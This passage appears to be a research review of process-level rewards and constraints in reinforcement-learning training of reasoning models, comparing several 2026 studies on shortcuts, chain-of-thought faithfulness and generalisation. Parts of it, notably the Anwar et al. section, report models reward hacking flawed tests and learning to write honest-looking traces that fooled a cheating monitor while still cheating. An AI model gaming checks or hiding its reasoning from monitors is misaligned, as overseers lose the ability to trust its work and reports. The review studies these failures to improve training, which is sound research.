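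In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a larger block of code and return the whole block. It often stopped copying after the part it had changed. When the researchers reordered the code so that later parts also needed changes, it completed the task as well as before. The model was leaving out text it could treat as unimportant, even though the instructions asked for it. Another language model that read the reasoning traces could not predict when this would happen.

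On one test, however, the model became more honest in its traces. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. After training with the length penalty, the model more often acknowledged in its trace that its answer depended on the hint. The same was true of two other models. Shorter responses explained only part of the increase, because acknowledgments also became more common among traces of the same length.

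The finding depends on how the researchers define an honest trace. An earlier study that searched for words such as "professor" found the opposite. Its measure would count a trace as honest even if the model mentions the professor's opinion and then claims to ignore it, while the newer measure counts a trace only if it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the results considerably.

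## Requirements on the content of reasoning

Limits on length and drift apply equally to sound and unsound reasoning. A process constraint applies to the content of the reasoning trace, and may require that the steps be correct, agree with the input, or lead to the model's answer. A shortcut that earns the full outcome reward can fail such a requirement, so process constraints might also help a model on new tasks. But most of these constraints also give the model information that plain GRPO does not, which makes their benefits hard to interpret.

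### A theory of why shortcuts win

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, offer a formal argument for process constraints. They describe each problem by two features. The causal feature $C$ is the logical structure from which the answer follows. The shortcut feature $S$ is a pattern, such as a typical phrase, that predicts the answer only in the training data. The argument rests on two assumptions:

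- On the training data, $S$ predicts the reward $R$ so well that $C$ adds nothing once $S$ is known. In symbols, $R \perp C \mid S$.
- The shortcut is much easier to learn, meaning that a model needs far fewer examples to learn it.

A model that encodes only the shortcut can then earn almost the full reward, and training tends to produce such a model. The paper assumes that training favors the easier rule, citing earlier work on gradient descent. It also defines ease of learning for a model that starts from random parameters, but reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on many worked solutions. For such a model, a routine calculation may be as easy to learn as a cue in the wording.

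A second theorem concerns errors on new kinds of problem. It uses a quantity called semantic coverage, $\eta$, the share of all problem types on which the training shortcut still works:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{new}}\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on new problems, and $\delta$ is the smallest average loss the model can have where the shortcut fails. Suppose the shortcut works on 70% of problems ($\eta = 0.7$) and the model guesses among four options on the rest. If the loss is the error rate, $\delta$ is 0.75, and the model gets at least 0.3 × 0.75 = 22.5% of problems wrong. The bound does not include the number of training examples, and adding a million more problems with the same cue would leave $\eta$ at 0.7.

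The proof starts from a model that already relies on the shortcut alone, so we can't use the bound to predict how often training produces one. Adding problems on which the cue fails would help by breaking the first assumption, since the shortcut would no longer predict the reward in training.

The third theorem covers process rewards. If a shortcut can't produce intermediate steps that pass a check, a model that uses it loses reward at those steps, so no model with the highest possible reward relies on it. Most of this conclusion is already in the premise. A model may find its answer by a shortcut and still write acceptable steps, as in the idle traces described earlier. The checker may also use shortcuts. Chen and colleagues allow for an imperfect checker, as long as its blind spots don't coincide with the model's shortcuts.

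### Arithmetic with changed rules

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 500 problems from the MATH test set, each under an altered rule. They kept the 472 rewritten problems that had a solution. One altered rule puts addition before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The familiar rule is the shortcut, and the model has to reason from the new rule in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

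| Model | Reward in training | Ordinary rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process rewards made little difference to accuracy under ordinary rules but raised it by 15 to 30 points under changed rules. The models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated with the old one.

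These gaps are very large, but the paper does not describe the training problems or explain where the step scores came from. If the process-trained models had been trained on problems with changed rules, the test would partly measure the effect of that training. The paper also gives no scores for the models before this training. The habit of multiplying first comes from pretraining, so the outcome reward may only have left it in place.

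Chen and colleagues report that, under outcome rewards, the gap in accuracy between ordinary and changed rules was 29.9 points for the 3B model and 35.6 for the 7B model. They suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. However, the 7B model was more accurate under both sets of rules, and the gap was wider only because its lead over the 3B model was larger under the ordinary ones.

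In a further experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations, using examples in which a symbol did not have its usual meaning, such as a plus sign that stood for multiplication. In the outcome-trained model, the classifiers could identify the symbol from the first layer, but they identified the operation hardly better than chance at any layer. In the process-trained model, accuracy for the operation rose in layers 16 to 24. These results fit the theory, but they come from one run per model.

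The experiments do not measure $\eta$ or vary the amount of training data, so they do not test the claim that more data of the same kind does not help.

### Reasoning that agrees with the answer and the image

A trace can contradict the answer that follows it. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about the position of objects in images. They fine-tuned the model on about 45,000 worked traces, then trained it with GRPO on about 49,000 examples, rewarding the answer and the format of the response. Over 1,000 steps of GRPO, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one response, the reasoning pointed to a lamp but the answer was a box. The box was correct, so a response like this earns the full outcome reward.

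Their method adds three requirements:

- **Consistency:** a judge model reads the trace and the answer, without the image, and decides whether the answer follows.
- **Semantic grounding:** a judge model that sees the image checks each sentence that describes it. The score is the share of accurate sentences.
- **Spatial grounding:** the coordinates in the trace must match annotated boxes around the relevant objects.

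The targets are 95%, 95% and 70%. Self-adjusting multipliers, like those in Constrained GRPO, give more weight to any requirement the model is failing. The first two scores count only when the answer is correct, because otherwise the model could meet those targets with coherent and accurate descriptions that end in a wrong answer.

Inconsistency fell to 1.7%, the share of accurate visual sentences rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, and average accuracy rose by two points. The table compares accuracy on each benchmark, in per cent, with the original model's accuracy when it answered without reasoning.

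| Benchmark | Original model, no reasoning | GRPO | Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench-2D | 77.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| CVBench-3D | 83.8 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MindCube | 35.1 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| MMVP | 75.8 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| OmniSpatial | 45.2 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.0 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| SAT-Real | 63.1 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| **Average** | 64.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |

More than half of the average gain over GRPO comes from MindCube, a benchmark of questions about scenes shown in several images. MindCube also had the highest rate of inconsistent reasoning under GRPO, 57.1%. OmniSpatial had the second-highest rate, 44.0%, and the second-largest gain. This suggests that the requirements helped most where the reasoning was most often inconsistent with the answer. Even so, the original model did better on three of the seven benchmarks when it answered without reasoning.

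Given the benchmark sizes, each average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the two-point gain is a little under two standard errors of the difference. The 7.6-point gain on MindCube is more than three standard errors. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points on average.

Kancheti and colleagues also tried other ways of using the same scores.

| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
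|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and spatial scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and spatial scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency alone, standardised separately | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| All three scores, standardised separately, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| All three scores, standardised separately, self-adjusting weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

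In the second row, which is the most informative about generalisation, adding the scores to the reward removed most of the inconsistency without improving accuracy. A model can become consistent by letting its reasoning determine the answer, or by adjusting the reasoning to fit an answer it has already chosen. Only the first change should help on new questions, and a consistency judge can't distinguish the two. The differences among the last three rows are small enough to be chance.

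### A reward for matching steps

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on invented stories about people who give, lend, sell, break and repair objects, so they controlled everything the model had seen. A deductive question asks for the state of an object after certain events, and an abductive question asks for a missing event. For example, if Alice owns a ball in one sentence and Bob sells the same ball in the next, some event must have transferred it from Alice to Bob.

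After pretraining, the model was trained with GRPO. A correct answer received a reward of $1-w$, plus another $w$ if every step of the trace matched the reference solution, and a wrong answer received 0. The main experiments used $w=0.8$, and a further experiment varied $w$ from 0 to 1 with two mixes of training problems. With a pure outcome reward ($w=0$), the abductive score fell below its level before reinforcement learning in both mixes. A weight of 0.2 was enough to restore it, while deductive gains were largest at 0.8.

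GRPO's standardisation may explain why a small weight is enough, just as it lets a tiny length penalty dominate. If all answers in a group are correct and half of the traces match the reference, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether $w$ is 0.2 or 0.8.

The drop under the outcome reward is hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues count a response as correct only if both its answer and its trace match the reference. A model that is not rewarded for its trace can depart from the reference steps and score lower even if its answers are just as good. Scoring the answers separately would show whether abductive reasoning itself got worse. The experiment also used only one run per setting.

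The main experiments test transfer better because 14 of the 15 training mixes left out some combinations of chain length and story complexity. On deductive, inductive and analogy problems, the model improved about 50% to 70% as much on the omitted combinations as on those it trained on. It did not improve on abductive problems from the omitted combinations. In six of the ten mixes tested for significance, it solved a smaller share of these problems at least once in 128 attempts than it had before reinforcement learning. The largest drop was 17.9 points. All these runs used a process weight of 0.8, so even a strong requirement on the steps did not make abductive skill transfer.

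Broader data helped overall. With the same number of training tasks, training on a mix that extended both chain length and complexity gave first-attempt accuracy 7.2 points higher than extending only length, and 5.5 points higher than extending only complexity. That agrees with Chen and colleagues' emphasis on coverage. But first-attempt accuracy also generally rose when the researchers added more data of the same kind, increasing the training budget from 22,000 tasks to 440,000. This doesn't refute the bound, because the bound concerns a model that relies on a shortcut, and the stories contained no deliberate shortcut.

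### Credit up to the first mistake

Cliff, the method of Han and colleagues, uses a larger teacher model to locate mistakes, but does not require the model being trained to follow a reference solution. The teacher first solves the problem. If the teacher's answer fails the automatic check, the method applies ordinary GRPO to the group of completions. Otherwise, the teacher compares each completion with its own solution and marks the first mistake in any completion it judges to be wrong. Tokens from that point on keep the usual negative advantage, while earlier tokens start at zero. The method then subtracts the average over all tokens in the group.

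If each completion in the earlier group of six correct and two wrong ones has 100 tokens, and both wrong ones make their first mistake halfway through, GRPO gives every token in the wrong completions an advantage of −1.732. Cliff gives −0.217 to the tokens before the mistake, −1.949 to those from the mistake onward, and +0.361 to tokens in correct completions. Training with Cliff still makes the sound steps slightly less likely, but it lowers their probability much less than that of the mistake and what follows it.

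This also changes the pressure on length. If wrong completions are sound for a share $s$ of their length, Cliff favours longer completions whenever

$$\frac{L_{\text{cor}}}{L_{\text{inc}}}>1-s$$

In the earlier example, correct completions have 120 tokens and wrong ones have 200, so the ratio is 0.6. GRPO, whose threshold is 1, pushes towards shorter completions, but Cliff with $s=0.5$ pushes towards longer ones. In practice, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1,506 tokens on mathematics problems with Cliff and 1,279 with GRPO. Rewarding the sound part as much as a correct completion raised the average to 1,959 tokens but lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.0%. Han and colleagues suggest that the model was padding its early steps. They also treat completions that hit the length limit as wrong from the first token, so the model can't gain by never finishing.

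They tested Cliff in 12 settings, combining two student models, three teachers, and two domains, mathematics and programming. The 7% advantage they report over GRPO is relative, and the average gain is 2.1 percentage points. To check whether the teacher alone explained the gain, they also ran GRPO with the teacher's verdict on each completion but without the location of the mistake.

| Average score | GRPO | GRPO with teacher's verdict | Cliff |
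|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 6 settings | 55.7% | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Programming, 6 settings | 23.0% | 24.1% | 24.9% |
| All 12 settings | 39.3% | 40.0% | 41.5% |

Almost all of the gain in mathematics depended on knowing where the mistake was, but in programming the verdict alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

The benefit also depended on the teacher being right. On a sample of 100 completions, the three teachers agreed with the automatic check in 91% to 93% of cases when they had a correct reference solution, but in only 51% to 81% when the reference was incorrect. When Han and colleagues stopped discarding the teacher's wrong solutions, the Phi-4-mini student scored 48.3% on mathematics with the weakest teacher, compared with 49.8% under plain GRPO. A constraint based on poor judgements can therefore be worse than having no constraint, as the audio experiment with a weaker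 judge also suggested.

### Keeping to the evidence

When a question requires combining facts from several documents, a model trained with an outcome reward can instead guess the answer from one document or from memorized facts. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward that discourages guessing with a check on each reasoning step.

The model may answer or say that it doesn't know. If the starting model answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ incorrectly, a correct response gets a reward of $y_0$, a mistaken refusal gets 0 and a wrong answer gets $-x_0$. With 60% correct and 30% wrong at the start, the rewards are +0.3, 0 and −0.6. Guessing on an answerable question then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess is right more than two thirds of the time, which is the starting model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

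A verifier then checks whether each step uses only the passages needed for the answer. Steps that pass get full credit when the completion has a positive advantage and a reduced penalty when the advantage is negative. Steps that fail get only a fraction of the credit or the full penalty. A correct answer reached by luck therefore only weakly reinforces the irrelevant steps before it.

Across three sets of multi-document questions, the model gave correct responses 1.6 percentage points more often than models trained with earlier reinforcement-learning methods, and false answers 4.7 points less often. Gui and colleagues also tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and GSM8K, and report that accuracy improved by 10.8 points on average and false answers fell by 8.4 points. Mathematics is far from the training task, so this is unusually direct evidence that the gains transfer.

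Accuracy improved more on tasks outside training than on questions like those in training, but the share of supported steps rose by only 6.5% on the outside tasks, compared with 31.1% on the familiar questions. The step check therefore did not necessarily cause the larger gain in accuracy, and the new reward for answers and refusals may explain part of it. The verifier also uses a list of the passages that each question requires, which a plain outcome reward does not use.

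### Requirements that cost accuracy

A requirement on reasoning can help readers and still make a model worse at its task. The traces of DeepSeek's R1-Zero often mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 with an added reward for the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the traces easier to read. Unlike a teacher's corrections, this reward contains no information about the right answer, so it is a cleaner test of whether a constraint on reasoning improves performance by itself.

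In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested two other requirements in deliberately flawed training environments. In programming, a solution only had to pass two visible tests, and a hidden third test helped show whether it worked in general. In mathematics, the checking program accepted any negative number. In the third environment, the model translated theorems into the proof language Lean and was rewarded for any statement that compiled, even a meaningless one.

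The first requirement was that a monitor model find no sign of cheating in the trace. In programming, the model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to write traces that looked honest and went back to cheating. In the other two environments, the monitor slowed the spread of cheating but didn't stop it, and the monitor became less accurate. Some traces contained correct intermediate steps and then an answer that exploited the flaw. The theorem about process rewards excludes this case by assuming that a shortcut can't produce acceptable steps.

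The second requirement was that the trace should help predict the output. For each completion, the researchers estimated

$$\hat I_i=\log \pi(o_i\mid z_i)-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(o_i\mid z_k)$$

where $o_i$ is the output, $z_i$ is its trace, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the output after a trace, and $K$ is the number of traces in the group, here 16. If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other 15, the average is 0.15 and the estimate is log 6, or about 1.8. If the probability is 0.9 after every trace, the estimate is zero. The researchers divide the estimate by the output's length, multiply it by a constant and cap the result.

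With this reward added to the other two, the programming model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and cheating in Lean became much less common. The traces also explained the answers more completely. On a scale from 0 to 4, the programming model's traces scored 0.8 with the task reward alone, 1.7 with the monitor added, and 2.6 with both the monitor and this reward.

In another test, the same kind of reward lowered accuracy. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions from GPQA. Its accuracy was 81.6% with the reward for informative traces and 91.4% with the task reward alone. The loss disappeared when the prompt described how the grading worked. The model reached 91.3% with one such prompt and 90.0% with a more detailed one, compared with 89.8% for the task reward alone under the more detailed prompt. Because the result depends so much on the prompt, it is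 hard to say how much the requirement normally lowers accuracy.

The formula suggests one way the bonus could lower accuracy. Suppose that 15 traces in a group lead to the right answer and one leads to a wrong answer, and that each answer has a probability of 0.9 after a trace that supports it and 0.03 after one that doesn't. The estimate is about 2.4 for the wrong answer and 0.06 for each right one, so the trace with the wrong answer earns a larger bonus. The cap limits this effect, and Anwar and colleagues found no evidence that the model was varying its outputs to earn the bonus.

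### Constraint or extra supervision

Most of the successful methods here combine a process constraint with extra knowledge from a larger model, a reference solution or human annotation. That knowledge can improve a model even if the constraint itself does nothing, so the gains may not come from regularisation. The table shows what each process signal adds and how far the test tasks were from the training tasks.

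| Study | What the process signal adds | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Scores for individual steps, from an unstated source | Familiar problems with changed rules. Without a description of the training data, it is unclear whether they were held out |
| Kancheti and colleagues | A judge's reading of the trace and the image, and annotated boxes | Mostly new benchmarks, but the same kind of question. SAT-Real comes from the same project as some training data |
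| Zhu and colleagues | A complete reference trace | New stories from the same generator, some at difficulty levels left out of training |
| Han and colleagues | The location of the first mistake, according to a larger model | New problems in the same subject as the training problems |
| Gui and colleagues | The passages that each question requires | Similar questions, and mathematics as a new subject |
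| Anwar and colleagues | For informative traces, nothing from outside the model | The same tasks as in training, with stricter checks for cheating |

Cliff's comparison with the teacher's verdict is only a partial control. The teacher is the same in both cases, but only Cliff receives the additional information of where a mistake occurs. The consistency check in Faithful GRPO is closer to a pure constraint, because its judge sees neither the image nor the correct answer. Used alone, this check raised accuracy by one point, which could be due to chance.

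A fuller control would compare four training runs that start from the same model and use the same problems:

1. The first run uses only the outcome reward.
2. The second adds the process constraint, with a judge that scores every trace.
3. The third gives the model the same judgements as text to learn from, such as a faulty solution followed by the judge's correction, but rewards only the final answer.
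4. The fourth uses the same scores as the second but shuffles them among the completions in each group, so that they no longer say anything about a particular trace.

The third run provides the information without the constraint. The fourth keeps the spread of rewards but not the information, because even random rewards can change a model trained with GRPO. All four models should then take the same tests on a different kind of task, without a judge and with the shortcut removed. If the second model does better than the other three, the requirement on the trace has probably improved generalisation. If the third does as well as the second, the information from the judge could explain the gain on its own.

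The judge could instead be a frozen copy of the starting model, which would cost less to run. It would add no knowledge from a stronger model, but it may detect mistakes when reading that it would make when writing. It would suit the consistency requirement best, because comparing a trace with its answer takes much less skill than solving the problem.
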